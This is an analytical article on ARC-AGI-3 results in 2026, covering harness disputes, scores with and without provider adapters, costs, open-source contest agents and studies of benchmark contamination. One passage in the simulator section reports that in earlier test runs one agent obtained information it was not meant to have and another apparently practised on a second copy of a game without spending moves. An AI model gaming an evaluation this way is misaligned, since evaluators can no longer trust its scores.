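ARC Prize had announced in March that its official ranking would not use a harness. It wanted to measure how a model handles games it was not prepared for, which human testers also play without preparation. If someone who has studied the games writes a harness, the score partly reflects that person's intelligence. Chollet argued that if ordinary people can learn the games without instructions, a truly general AI should be able to as well.

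The foundation's main evidence was an experiment with researchers at Duke University, who built a harness while working on three public games: ls20, ft09 and vc33. A long record of 64-by-64 grids soon overwhelms a model, so the harness let the model search its earlier moves by writing Python code. With it, the model solved all three games in about as many moves as people. ARC Prize then tested the harness on the whole public set, most of which the researchers had not had access to. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% either way.

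ARC Prize concluded that success on seen games does not carry over to unseen ones, and The Decoder reported the result as 97.1% on a known game against 0% on an unfamiliar one. But TR87, the supposedly known game, is not one of the three games that *ARC-AGI-3* says the researchers worked with. Unless the researchers had seen TR87 some other way, their harness worked on one new game and failed on another. That would suggest that transfer is inconsistent, a much weaker conclusion than ARC Prize's.

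The experiment also shows that the model could read the grids and send valid moves, or it would never have reached 97.1%. On TR87 at least, it lacked a workable way to use its own history. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox, one of the people behind the Duke harness, and co-authors later won first place in the 2026 paper track with a system that lets a model search a complete history of what it saw and did.

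### What the official set-up threw away

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI's staff, because the model had finished Pokémon FireRed and beaten a randomised daily challenge in a card game released after the model's training data ended. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the low score to ARC Prize's software, which included a plain harness.

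OpenAI's models write private reasoning before each reply. ARC Prize's software discarded that reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to interpret the game again each time. It could see its past moves and its short notes about them, but not the reasoning behind them.

The software also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the limit holds about 42 grids. People need about 50 moves for the sixth level of vc33, so a model that took as many moves would have the start of the level deleted before it finished.

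OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. With retained reasoning, the model keeps its earlier private thinking. With compaction, the software summarises an overlong conversation instead of cutting it off. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text because it no longer started over at every move.

Both of those figures are for the public games. The official 7.8% is for the semi-private games, which are harder, so the widely quoted jump from 7.8% to 38.3% overstates the effect of the settings. The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, has the same problem, since Opus 5's 30.2% is for the semi-private games. If GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell by the same proportion from public to semi-private games under the new settings as under the old, it would be about 22%, below Opus 5's.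 This estimate is crude, but the published numbers don't allow a fairer comparison.

OpenAI's finding also limits what the analysis of the 160 runs can show. ARC Prize reported that GPT-5.5 kept naming the right idea and then dropping it. A model that lost its reasoning after each move would behave the same way, however good its reasoning was. The diagnosis may still be right about Opus 4.7, which held on to its wrong theories. In July, Alberto had wondered whether the low scores were an artifact that would disappear once models had better memory, and for OpenAI's models that was already partly true.

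Chollet accepted much of the criticism. According to the reply quoted in The Decoder, harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format are still not allowed, but general-purpose settings available to any API customer are. Chollet conceded that testing each company's model with different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost.

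### Two scores for one model

From September, ARC Prize ran models both in the standard harness and with a provider adapter, and published both results. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness at its highest reasoning setting, for $26,098. With the adapter, it scored 99.9% at the "high" setting, for $18,817.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely shared comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, sets a new model in the adapter against an old one in the standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. With both models in the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. OpenAI cited the result in declaring the start of an AGI era, but ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

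The most surprising result in ARC Prize's tests, which TNW singled out, was that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points more than in the standard harness with reasoning at maximum. With reasoning off, there is presumably little hidden thinking to preserve, so most of the advantage must have come from how the adapter keeps the game's history. On the games both versions solved, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and finished 3.66 times as fast.

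In the November results, the gap between standard and adapter scores was 16.5 points for Claude Fable 5.2, about 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra and almost 48 for Gemini 4 Argon. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by eleven points in the standard ranking but trails it with the adapter, where all the top models score within three points of 100%. Fable 5.2's adapter score is 2.3 points short of 100%, or about one and a quarter games out of 55.

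### The same conditions, or the conditions customers use

There is a good argument for comparing models in the standard harness. Each provider's adapter is different software, and part of it runs on the provider's servers, where nobody else can inspect it. An adapter score partly reflects how well that software summarises long conversations, so if two models are equally good, the one with the clumsier summaries will score lower. The standard harness is the same for every model. It also requires the model to decide what to write down, a skill that matters in any long job given to an AI agent. Fable 5.2 seems to be better at this than GPT-6.2 Astra.

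OpenAI's strongest point is that identical test conditions can put some models at a greater disadvantage than others. Its models were trained to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so removing it tests them in a way nobody uses them and harms them more than a model trained differently. The Decoder also notes a complaint that ARC Prize may have been using an older interface without features that Anthropic's models already had.

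The human testers in RHAE's comparison remembered what they had been thinking from one move to the next, and did not have to start each turn from a few lines of notes. If the aim is to compare a machine's learning with a person's, taking away only the machine's memory makes the comparison unfair.

That last point matters most when the subject is how AI compares with people.

The choice of harness matters less for measuring how far models have improved, because only the standard harness has scores going back to March. Those scores rose from 0.5% to 81.2%, so better models account for most of the overall gain whichever harness one prefers.

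Chollet's distinction between general and benchmark-specific settings is sensible but hard to enforce. A company that knows its model will face long games on large grids can tune its general-purpose summaries for those games, and every customer will still be able to use the feature. ARC Prize partly anticipated this in its March paper, which predicted that companies would build the best ideas from outside harnesses into their APIs. Chain-of-thought prompting had followed that path, starting as a way of wording requests and later becoming part of OpenAI's o1. Preserved reasoning and compaction were already built into the APIs when the games came out.

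### Dollars per game

ARC Prize reports the cost of a whole run, so dividing by the 55 semi-private games gives the cost per game. These are GPT-6 Astra's figures at four reasoning settings:

| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Cost per game | Adapter score | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $475 | 98.6% | $315 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $678 | 98.4% | $330 |
| High | 54.8% | $740 | 99.9% | $342 |
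| Medium | 38.6% | $874 | 98.4% | $351 |

More reasoning usually raised costs on the static puzzles, but it lowers them on ARC-AGI-3 because a model that reasons more wins in fewer moves, and each move requires another request in which the model rereads the game's history. Astra's list price is $10 per million input tokens, according to TNW, so reading a full window of 175,000 tokens costs $1.75 a move before any discount for repeated text.

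The four adapter scores differ by 1.5 points, less than the value of one game, so the choice between them depends mostly on price. Differences this small mean little. According to TNW, OpenAI's score for Astra changed by almost as much between the draft sent to journalists (98.6%) and the published post (99.99%).

The early failed runs cost less in total but much more relative to their scores. GPT-5.5's run cost around $10,000, or $182 a game, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Claude Opus 4.8's run in June cost about the same and scored 1.5%. That is roughly $12,000 for each full game's worth of score, compared with $342 for Astra in the adapter.

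All the Astra runs in the table cost more than $10,000, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still lists as the limit for showing a system. The foundation published them anyway, including the first near-perfect score.

People are still far cheaper than Astra. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, the median human attempt of 7.4 minutes costs $3.70, about a ninetieth of Astra's price, although a single person often fails to finish a game. Astra's price may soon be beaten. On ARC-AGI-1, Gemini 3 Pro matched o3-preview's low-compute score within a year for about a fiftieth of the cost, and a similar drop would bring the cost of an ARC-AGI-3 game to about $7.

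## Open-source agents on ARC-AGI-3

Entries to the Kaggle contest on ARC-AGI-3 ran offline, so they could not use the commercial models that scored above 97% on the benchmark in the autumn of 2026. The best of the 4,923 teams, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. Fifteen months earlier, it had won a trial contest with 12.58%, using an agent that relied largely on brute force. Its next agent was a language model that writes Python while it plays, and much of the research since then has been about how much other software such a model needs.

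### From brute force to writing code

ARC Prize ran the preview competition in July and August 2025, and teams competed to complete the most levels in three hidden games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* lists the winner as StochasticGoose, which completed 18 levels. Dries Smit of Tufa Labs wrote it with advice from Jack Cole, whose MindsAI team had the top score in 2024. Will Dick's Blind Squirrel came second with 13 levels and a score of 6.71%.

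StochasticGoose searched only among moves that changed the picture on the screen. In a game where the player can click any of 4,096 cells, there are about 69 billion possible sequences of three clicks. If only 20 cells respond, 8,000 sequences remain, and a program can try many of them. StochasticGoose still needs far more moves than a person, and after the trial ARC Prize began to score agents on how few moves they use. Tim Scarfe, who interviewed the Tufa team for a podcast, reports that StochasticGoose's performance collapsed under the new scoring.

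Its successor, The Duck, won the first of the contest's two milestone prizes, $25,000 for the best open-source entry by the end of June 2026. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1*, it runs Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. The software stores the game state in Python variables, and the model works in a live Python session, repeatedly reasoning, running code, making a move and looking at the result. The model can view the board as an image or a grid of characters, or zoom in on one region.

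When the conversation gets too long, the Duck's software deletes the oldest messages. ARC Prize's official test software did the same to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI blamed this for part of that model's low score. The Duck is less affected because anything the model has stored in a Python variable can remain available after the message that stored it is deleted.

Tufa Labs credited its gains to image input and better base models. The model played worse with the team's hand-built tools than when it was left to improvise.

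### Reki and forge

The two runner-up agents in June did not write code. Reki, in second place, sent images of recent screens to Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. The model returned a short description of what had changed, a plan and the next one to four moves. About every ten steps, it also updated a written reflection on the game so far.

Reki used a few fixed rules to choose exploratory clicks. It favoured small shapes in rare colours, which are more likely to be buttons, and stopped clicking on a kind of object once clicks on it had repeatedly done nothing. Its developer could measure what each feature added by switching it on or off separately.

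Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad's forge, in third place, used the same model in much the same way but had many more optional features. It could generate several candidate moves and have an "arbiter" choose among them, or make safe, reversible moves when the model was unsure. Its best-scoring run had all of these extra features turned off.

Two of the three winning teams therefore found that more elaborate software did not help. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a later paper on small open models, describes how such additions can fail. In one experiment, the software saved space by replacing the model's earlier code with short comments describing what the code had done. The model began to imitate the comments, writing them instead of working code in 97.7% of its turns, and it cleared none of 97 levels. Another addition let the model hand parts of the job to copies of itself,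 but it never did so productively.

The same paper argues that small models struggle more with seeing the board than with planning, which fits what Tufa Labs said about images. Its agent receives a short briefing that code computes from the grid. The briefing lists measured facts, such as two identical squares being level with each other, separately from guesses that the model should test by making a move. Even for the opening screen of one game, the briefing had to leave out 40 facts to stay short.

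### Why the public games were a poor guide

Murad also said that checks on the public games had not reliably predicted leaderboard results. One reason is that the public games are easier than the hidden ones, as GPT-5.6 Sol's scores showed.

That alone would not mislead a developer who only wants to know which of two versions is better, but the small number of games and luck would. There are 25 public games, so each is worth four points, and a version that wins one more game by chance looks four points better. The same agent can win a game on one run and lose it on the next.

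The problem affects research as well as contest entries, because outside researchers can run experiments only on the public games. Controlled studies on these games can show which parts of an agent matter, but small score differences between versions mean little, and the scores can't establish how well an agent would do on hidden games.

### A complete record that the model searches with code

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which won first prize in the contest's paper track, is about what an agent should remember. It describes a trade-off in existing systems. An agent that saves everything cannot easily find what it needs, while one that saves summaries may discard a detail that matters 200 moves later. Over 500 moves, the grids alone come to about two million characters, more than ten times what ARC Prize's standard software kept in view.

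The Duke University team's software records every move in a text file, which the model searches by writing programs. Each entry contains the move's number, the level, the score, the agent's plan and the resulting grid, and the software never summarises or deletes any of it. To learn what matters in a level, the agent can search the file for every move after which the score changed. In one game, an agent wrote a script that replayed its recorded moves through its own model of the rules and compared the predicted grids with the real ones.

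The baselines were the same coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, without the log, though they could still run code and save their own notes. On the 25 public games, with at most 500 moves a game, adding the log raised the average score by 18 points across three commercial models. GPT-5.5 went from 24.0% to 41.2%.

Fox and colleagues then restricted what GPT-5.5 could do with the log:

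| Tools available | Score |
|---|---|
| Log, reading files only | 23.1% |
| Log, plus text search | 27.2% |
| Log, plus Python | 38.3% |
| Log, plus writing and editing files | 41.2% |
| No log, all tools | 24.0% |

The agent did no better with a log it couldn't search than with no log at all. Access to Python added the most, 11 points, while the ability to write notes added only three. Wiping the agent's own files after every turn hardly changed its score when it had the log (40.7%), but the agent without a log lost four points because it relied on its own notes. Shrinking the model's context window from 244,000 tokens to 64,000 did not hurt the agent with the log either.

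The gain from the log depended on the game. In cd82, the bucket-and-paint game that Opus 4.7 failed to beat in the spring, both agents did well because the current screen shows nearly everything the player needs. In m0r0, the player steers two blocks through a maze at once. The agent with the log wrote its own simulator for this game, though no prompt had asked for one, and searched it for routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five runs, compared with 34.2% for the agent without the log.

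The new method is general enough to address part of ARC Prize's objection to harnesses, which was based partly on an earlier Duke harness that scored 0% on the game bp35. Its instructions are about 30 lines long, and it also improved results on NetHack, a dungeon game in which death ends the run. When the log was carried over across five successive games, GPT-5.6's best results averaged 24.5% on a 100-point progress scale, compared with 13.5% without the log. The agent now makes progress on bp35, but the game is expensive to play. When Fox and colleagues raised the limit to 2,000 moves, Claude Fable 5 scored 94.6% on the public games for $1,500, and bp35 accounted for $298 of the total for the better of two attempts.

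*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reuses the loop and reports a similar lesson about notes. An earlier version of the agent kept its memory in prose and condensed 2,416 entries into 106. It could not run prose rules against the record of past moves, so it had no mechanical way to find out that a rule was wrong. The later version wrote its rules as scripts.

### Does the agent need a simulator?

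Many of the strongest public agents go further than Fox's and require the model to maintain a program that simulates the game. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* introduced one such agent, built by Sergey Rodionov, in May. It combined several ideas, so it was unclear which ones mattered. In July, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) examined these ideas separately.

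Four versions of the agent, all running in Codex, add one requirement at a time:

1. The agent keeps a written description of how the game works. It may run Python whenever it likes but does not have to maintain a program.
2. The agent must also maintain a program that simulates the game, and use it for planning.
3. Between levels, the software also tells the agent to simplify its program, replacing special cases with shared rules.
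4. The agent must also make the program reproduce every past screen exactly, cell by cell. It receives templates and checking programs for this.

The simplification step rests on the same preference for short explanations as AlexNot and CompressARC. Each version played all 25 public games once with each of two models at two levels of reasoning effort, 400 playthroughs in all:

| Model and effort | 1. Description | 2. + Program | 3. + Simplification | 4. + Exact replay |
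|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16% | 33.54% | 30.60% | 39.16% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67% | 44.72% | 53.10% | 53.72% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85% | 51.16% | 58.35% | 65.64% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51% | 69.70% | 73.09% | 74.78% |

The model and its effort setting mattered most. Averaged over the four versions, scores rose from 34% in the top row to 73% in the bottom row. Requiring the agent to maintain a program lowered scores in three of the four rows. Simplification helped except with the weakest model and setting, where the agent may not yet have had a stable theory to simplify. Model weakness could also explain why hand-made tools hurt The Duck, since a small open model has less capacity for extra tasks.

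Most of these differences could be due to chance. Fox and colleagues' average over five runs with GPT-5.5 has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. If runs generally vary that much, the margin for a single run is about eight points, and ten of the twelve differences between neighbouring columns are smaller than that. The evidence for exact replay is stronger than the individual gaps alone provide, because it scored highest in every row. If the four versions were equally good, the same one would win all four rows by chance about one time in 64.

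Exact replay also cost more, using 1.8 to 3.3 times as many price-weighted tokens as the plain description. With GPT-5.5, exact replay at high effort scored 65.64%, while the plain description at extra-high effort scored 72.51% with a third of the tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget would have done better to spend it on more reasoning than on exact replay.

Rodionov later ran the first and fourth versions, with some updates, on GPT-5.6 Sol. At maximum effort, the plain description scored 95.97% and exact replay 98.77%. Both finished all 183 levels, and the plain version used 10,111 moves, compared with 17,135 for the human baselines combined. The same model had scored 13.3% on the same games in ARC Prize's test. Nearly all of that improvement came from the ordinary features of a coding agent (Python, files, one continuous conversation) and Rodionov's prompts, and it did not require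 a simulator. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports a result in between, 85.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol with a single agent and 50 lines of instructions, which replaced an earlier design with six roles and thousands of lines of code.

GPT-5.6 came out after the public games did, so its training data may include them. Rodionov hid the games' names from the agent, cut off its web access and stopped it from opening a second copy of the game. These precautions followed earlier tests with a weaker setup, in which one agent obtained information it was not meant to have and another apparently practised on a second copy without using up moves.

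### Schema, and the check after every move

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged simulators more favourably in *Schema* in September. Their agent writes its theory of the game as a program, tests the program against all past moves, and uses it to search for a sequence of moves that leads to a goal. It then plays the sequence one move at a time and compares each result with the program's prediction. In one level of ls20, the program predicted that a key would stay orange, but the key turned blue. After a mismatch like this, the software cancels the remaining moves and reports the mismatch to the model.

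On the ten public games that take people the most moves, with Claude Opus 4.8, the team replaced the program with prose or removed one of the other parts:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No testing against past moves | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| Prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No check after each move | 52.4% |

With only ten games, each is worth ten points, so the order of the middle rows may be due to chance. The recorded play shows more directly what each part of the agent does. In a level of cn04, where the player has to fit pieces together by their connectors, the complete agent needed 279 moves and the prose version needed 1,219. In a level of ls20 with a limited energy supply, the complete agent took 65 moves, while the agent that could not search took 233, although its program had predicted every earlier move correctly.

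In the game ls20, a version of the agent without the check after each move assumed that it could reuse a refuelling station. It continued for 42 moves after the first sign that its theory was wrong, returned to the empty station and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of this version's moves came after a sign of this kind, in plans that the complete agent would have abandoned.

This helps to reconcile the two studies. Rodionov's fourth version tested its program against past moves, as Schema does, but did not have to check each new move against a prediction. The agent's files included a tool for doing so, but no prompt mentioned it. Rodionov's experiment therefore did not test this check, the part whose removal hurt Schema most. The prose versions also differ, because Schema's lost a component that the rest of the system was built around, while Rodionov's was designed to work without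 one.

Schema's reported gain is less convincing. Zeng and colleagues report that Fable 5 scored 58.7% on all 25 public games in Claude Code and 99.2% in Schema. For GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, they report 62.3% in Codex and 96.7% in Schema. But Rodionov's plain-description agent, which also ran GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex at maximum effort, scored 95.97%. At extra-high effort it scored 92.34%, slightly more than Schema's 91.8%. So Schema's gain over Codex probably comes more from a weak baseline than from its design, at least for this model. These scores can't show which agent is better, because the two studies used different move limits and prompts, and both agents scored close to the maximum. The ablations on hard games with the weaker Opus 4.8 are better evidence that Schema's design helps.

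An earlier figure for Schema needs further correction. The July release, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, gives 98.98% on the public games, which are a less strict test than the hidden contest games. The team ran every game with Opus 4.8, reran those that scored below 80 with Fable 5, and kept the higher score. Keeping the best of several runs can raise scores considerably on these games. GPT-5.5 with Fox's log averaged 41.2% per run, but 60.1% when counting only the best of five runs on each game.

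Schema, too, works beyond ARC. On the 21 public games of DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, GPT-6 Astra at medium effort won 19 games with Schema and 11 without it. At maximum effort it won 21 with Schema and 19 without it, so Schema again helped less when the model could reason for longer.

### The final ranking

The contest closed in November. Faisal gives Tufa Labs' winning score, and the Fields Model Initiative's announcement, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), gives the margins behind it:

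| Place | Team | Score on the private games | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tufa Labs | 72.56% | $40,000 |
| 2 | Fields Model (Yi-Chia Chen, with Simon Frieder) | 71.16% | $15,000 |
| 3 | NVARC3 (Nvidia) | 59.30% | $10,000 |

First and second place are 1.40 points apart, which is less than the value of one game out of 55, so a rerun could easily reverse their order. The gap to third place equals six and a half games. Chen and Tufa Labs also led the ARC-AGI-2 track, which suggests that skill at getting the most from open models on limited hardware carries over between the two kinds of test.

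Better base models, which Tufa Labs credited in June for its gains, cannot alone account for the contest winner's 72.56%. DeepSeek's updated model, one of the strongest with public weights, scored only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3 when ARC Prize tested it in October, and it may not even have fitted on the contest's chips. Squared scoring exaggerates the difference, and the two tests used different hidden games, but the gap is too wide for either to explain. The software around the winning agents, or extra training on games, must therefore have contributed a great deal. This is consistent with Tufa Labs' statement if The Duck's Python session was already providing most of the software's benefit in June and each better model then used it more effectively.

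The winner also scored slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra did in the standard harness, but contest teams design their own harnesses, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

Nobody won the $700,000 grand prize, which requires a score of 100%. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, the prize carries over to the next annual contest.

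## Did models learn the puzzles or the test format?

Every score on a hidden ARC set rests on the assumption that the puzzles are new to the model. ARC Prize is concerned about an indirect form of contamination, in which a model practises on so many imitations of a test that little in the hidden set is new to it. A high score would then show skill at ARC-style puzzles, which is much narrower than a general ability to learn new rules. ARC Prize has not accused any company of obtaining the hidden tasks.

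### Beating a hidden test without seeing it

Chollet's original defence was variety. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a model that had memorised every public puzzle would still not know the answer to a hidden one. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, reasoning models weakened this defence because they can adapt what they know to problems that differ somewhat from their training data. A company could exploit this in four steps:

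1. A model writes new puzzles in the ARC style.
2. The model tries to solve them and writes out its reasoning.
3. A program checks the answers and keeps the reasoning that led to correct ones.
4. The company trains the model on that reasoning and starts again with the improved version.

The loop can run through millions of puzzles because each ARC puzzle has one exact answer, which a program can check without human help. With essay questions, a person or a fallible model would have to mark every answer.

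A rough calculation shows why millions of practice puzzles might be enough. If every rule were a chain of up to three operations from a stock of 50, there would be 50 + 2,500 + 125,000 = 127,550 possible rules, and a million puzzles would cover each one about eight times on average. Real ARC rules are less regular, but they also draw on a limited stock of ideas, such as gravity, symmetry and containment. With enough practice puzzles, most hidden puzzles would closely resemble some in the training data, and the model could reuse familiar reasoning instead of working out something new.

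Contestants have tried parts of this loop in public. The mixed results from synthetic puzzles made by NVARC and by Nguyen and Trinh suggest that training on imitations helps mainly if they are close to the real test. Companies can afford far more attempts than contestants can, and they rarely publish their training data.

### A colour code missing from the prompt

The organisers' main evidence comes from their test of Gemini 3 Deep Think in late 2025. Models receive ARC grids as digits, while people see them in colour, with 3 shown as green and 6 as magenta. Chollet and colleagues found that Gemini's reasoning on one puzzle referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", although their prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

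Gemini is unlikely to have matched the colours by luck, since a model that picked two different colours at random from ARC's ten would get both right one time in 90. ARC's numbering also doesn't follow the standard colour codes for text terminals, where 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan. Gemini must have learned ARC's colour key and recognised the test from the format of the digit arrays.

This shows that Gemini's training data included ARC material, but not how the material got there. The colour key appears in papers, blog posts and code across the web, so a model could learn it from ordinary web pages. Deliberate training on the public tasks would also explain it. Such training would break no rule, and OpenAI had openly done it with o3-preview. Chollet and colleagues concluded that models had overfitted to ARC-AGI-1 and 2 "accidentally or intentionally", but that they could not tell which or measure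 how much it had helped. They also credited reasoning models with genuine progress, but argued that, unlike people, these models reason well only in areas their training covers.

A small experiment by Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, comes closer to measuring the effect. They replaced each digit with a symbol, such as @ for 3, and gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the public evaluation tasks in both notations, twice each:

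| Public evaluation set | Digits | Symbols | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2%, 80.8% | 63.2%, 67.1% | 14 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5%, 23.5% | 16.8%, 13.5% | 8 points |

GPT-5.2 lost about a sixth of its score on ARC-AGI-1 and a third on ARC-AGI-2 when other symbols replaced the digits, even though the choice of symbol doesn't affect any puzzle's rule. Beger and colleagues attribute this to training on ARC tasks. But the drop could also come from models having seen far more tables of digits than of punctuation, or from tokenizers splitting rows of symbols awkwardly. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would be a cleaner test, because the input would still look like ordinary numbers but any memorised colour key would be wrong.

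The experiment also shows that much of the score does not depend on the notation. GPT-5.2 still solved 65% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles when they were written in symbols, while GPT-4o had solved 9% of them in digits. But a model that had practised on a million similar rules could probably use that practice in either notation, so the experiment can't rule out this kind of contamination.

### Right answers from unintended rules

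The main study, by Beger and colleagues, examined how models reach their answers. One of the researchers, Melanie Mitchell, is also an academic reviewer for ARC Prize. The study used ConceptARC, a set of simple ARC-style puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Three commercial models from 2025 each produced an output grid and stated the rule in words. The team then judged whether the stated rule matched the concept the puzzle was meant to test.

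In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the least frequent colours, sorted them by number and returned the second smallest. This rule fitted the demonstrations and gave the right answer on the test. For the row 2 5 7 both rules give 5, but for 5 2 7 the middle colour is 2 and Claude's rule still gives 5. In another puzzle, the task is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the shapes by size and then by colour number and removed the first two, which fitted the demonstrations but failed on the test.

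The results for 480 test grids, with the models reading digits and able to run Python, were:

| Solver | Correct grids | Correct grids that rested on an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 19% |
| People | 73.0% | 7% |

When only answers that use the intended rule count, o3's score falls from 75.6% to 55%, and the human score falls to between 54% and 68%. The human score is a range because the team could not classify the rules behind 19% of people's correct answers. o3 had a small lead over people, but on this count it ties them at best and more likely falls clearly behind.

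A model's stated rule may not be the one it used, but the team found that the grid matched the rule in over 90% of the cases it checked. Classifying the rules takes judgement, and pairs of annotators agreed about 85% of the time. The category also depends partly on chance. When the team ran the same puzzles three times, a model's rule stayed in the same category in only about 55% of cases.

The comparison is also not quite fair to the models, because people saw coloured pictures and the models saw digits. Nobody has tested whether people given digits would use numerical shortcuts too. Beger and colleagues reply that they are questioning the inference from a high score to humanlike reasoning, which people had drawn from tests that used digits.

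When the models received pictures instead of digits, o3's score dropped to 29.2%. It stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but had trouble drawing the answers. The format therefore made the score understate what o3 had understood from pictures and overstate what it had understood from digits. The models in the study are older than any that passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, and later ones may use fewer shortcuts.

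### Scores on newly written puzzles

If models had only learned the public puzzles, their scores should fall on new ones of the same difficulty. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that makes puzzles for ConceptARC's 16 concepts by combining a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action such as recolouring. The program produced 1,600 puzzles, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids. Eight open reasoning models averaged 54.39% on the original ConceptARC, which has been public since 2023, and 31.18% on the new puzzles.

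Contamination would explain the 23-point drop, but so would harder puzzles. In the original set, for example, a solver usually records a count as a separate bar, while in the new one it has to draw stripes over the input grid. Mondorf and colleagues reviewed every puzzle by hand to confirm that a solver could infer its rule, which makes the puzzles fair but doesn't make the two sets equally hard. The models also ranked in much the same order on both sets, so if contamination were the main cause, the stronger models must have benefited from it about as much as the weaker ones.

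Each puzzle had ten test grids. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids and got at least one right in 93% of the puzzles, but it solved all ten in only 23%. A standard ARC puzzle has one or two test grids, so a model can earn full credit for a rule that it applies unreliably or that works only in some cases.

Mondorf and colleagues also showed how strongly scores depend on practice. They trained VARC, the small image network, from scratch on the demonstrations of the 1,600 puzzles. It solved 17.6% of the test grids with three demonstrations per puzzle and 77.4% with 24, more than any of the reasoning models. The extra demonstrations illustrated the same rules that the test used, so the gain came from an extreme form of practice and doesn't suggest that the network became more intelligent. The result still shows how well a network with only 18 million weights can do when it trains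 on many examples of the rules being tested.

*PotARCin* tests whether a model that solves a puzzle can use the rule in other ways. The model must write the rule as a program, judge whether five new examples follow it, invent an example, repair a broken one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. Five commercial and open models solved 63% to 89% of the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks in the usual way but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new handmade puzzles, they passed all five tests on 1% to 8%.

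Some of that gap comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests, since a model with an independent 80% chance on each would pass them all only 33% of the time. The new puzzles are also probably harder than ARC-AGI-1's, and most of the models ran at low reasoning effort. Inconsistency between runs contributes too. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 of the 400 public tasks in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 tasks were the same. On tasks it had already passed, five different tests exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for one test repeated five times. Repeating a single test would therefore have exposed most of those failures.

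The study also found that the models accepted 47% to 71% of the wrong outputs that people had produced or designed for the new puzzles. These outputs looked like honest mistakes, and spotting them requires knowing the exact rule. This is better evidence of shallow understanding than the study's finding that when a model had written a correct program, its wrong answers on the other tests usually contradicted that program. That finding is nearly true by definition, because a wrong answer can hardly agree with a correct rule.

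### Witness, a benchmark that only one person holds

Practice on coloured grids should help less with ARC-AGI-3's games. But ARC Prize published 25 of the games in March 2026, so companies could then practise on those too. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5, unlike earlier models, after the format became public. Anthropic has not explained why Opus 5 scored 30.2% when Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%.

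Guanghan Ning has a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games called Witness, which companies could not have targeted. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, improving on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 statistically tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, although it had beaten Anthropic's Fable models by about ten points on ARC-AGI-3.

In one game built from common puzzle mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored lower than Opus 4.8. Ning argued that these results fit a model trained on data specific to the genre, but conceded that Witness can't show what data Anthropic used.

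Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, replied that a game with familiar mechanics may not test novelty, and that one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite trailing far behind overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness more broadly, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

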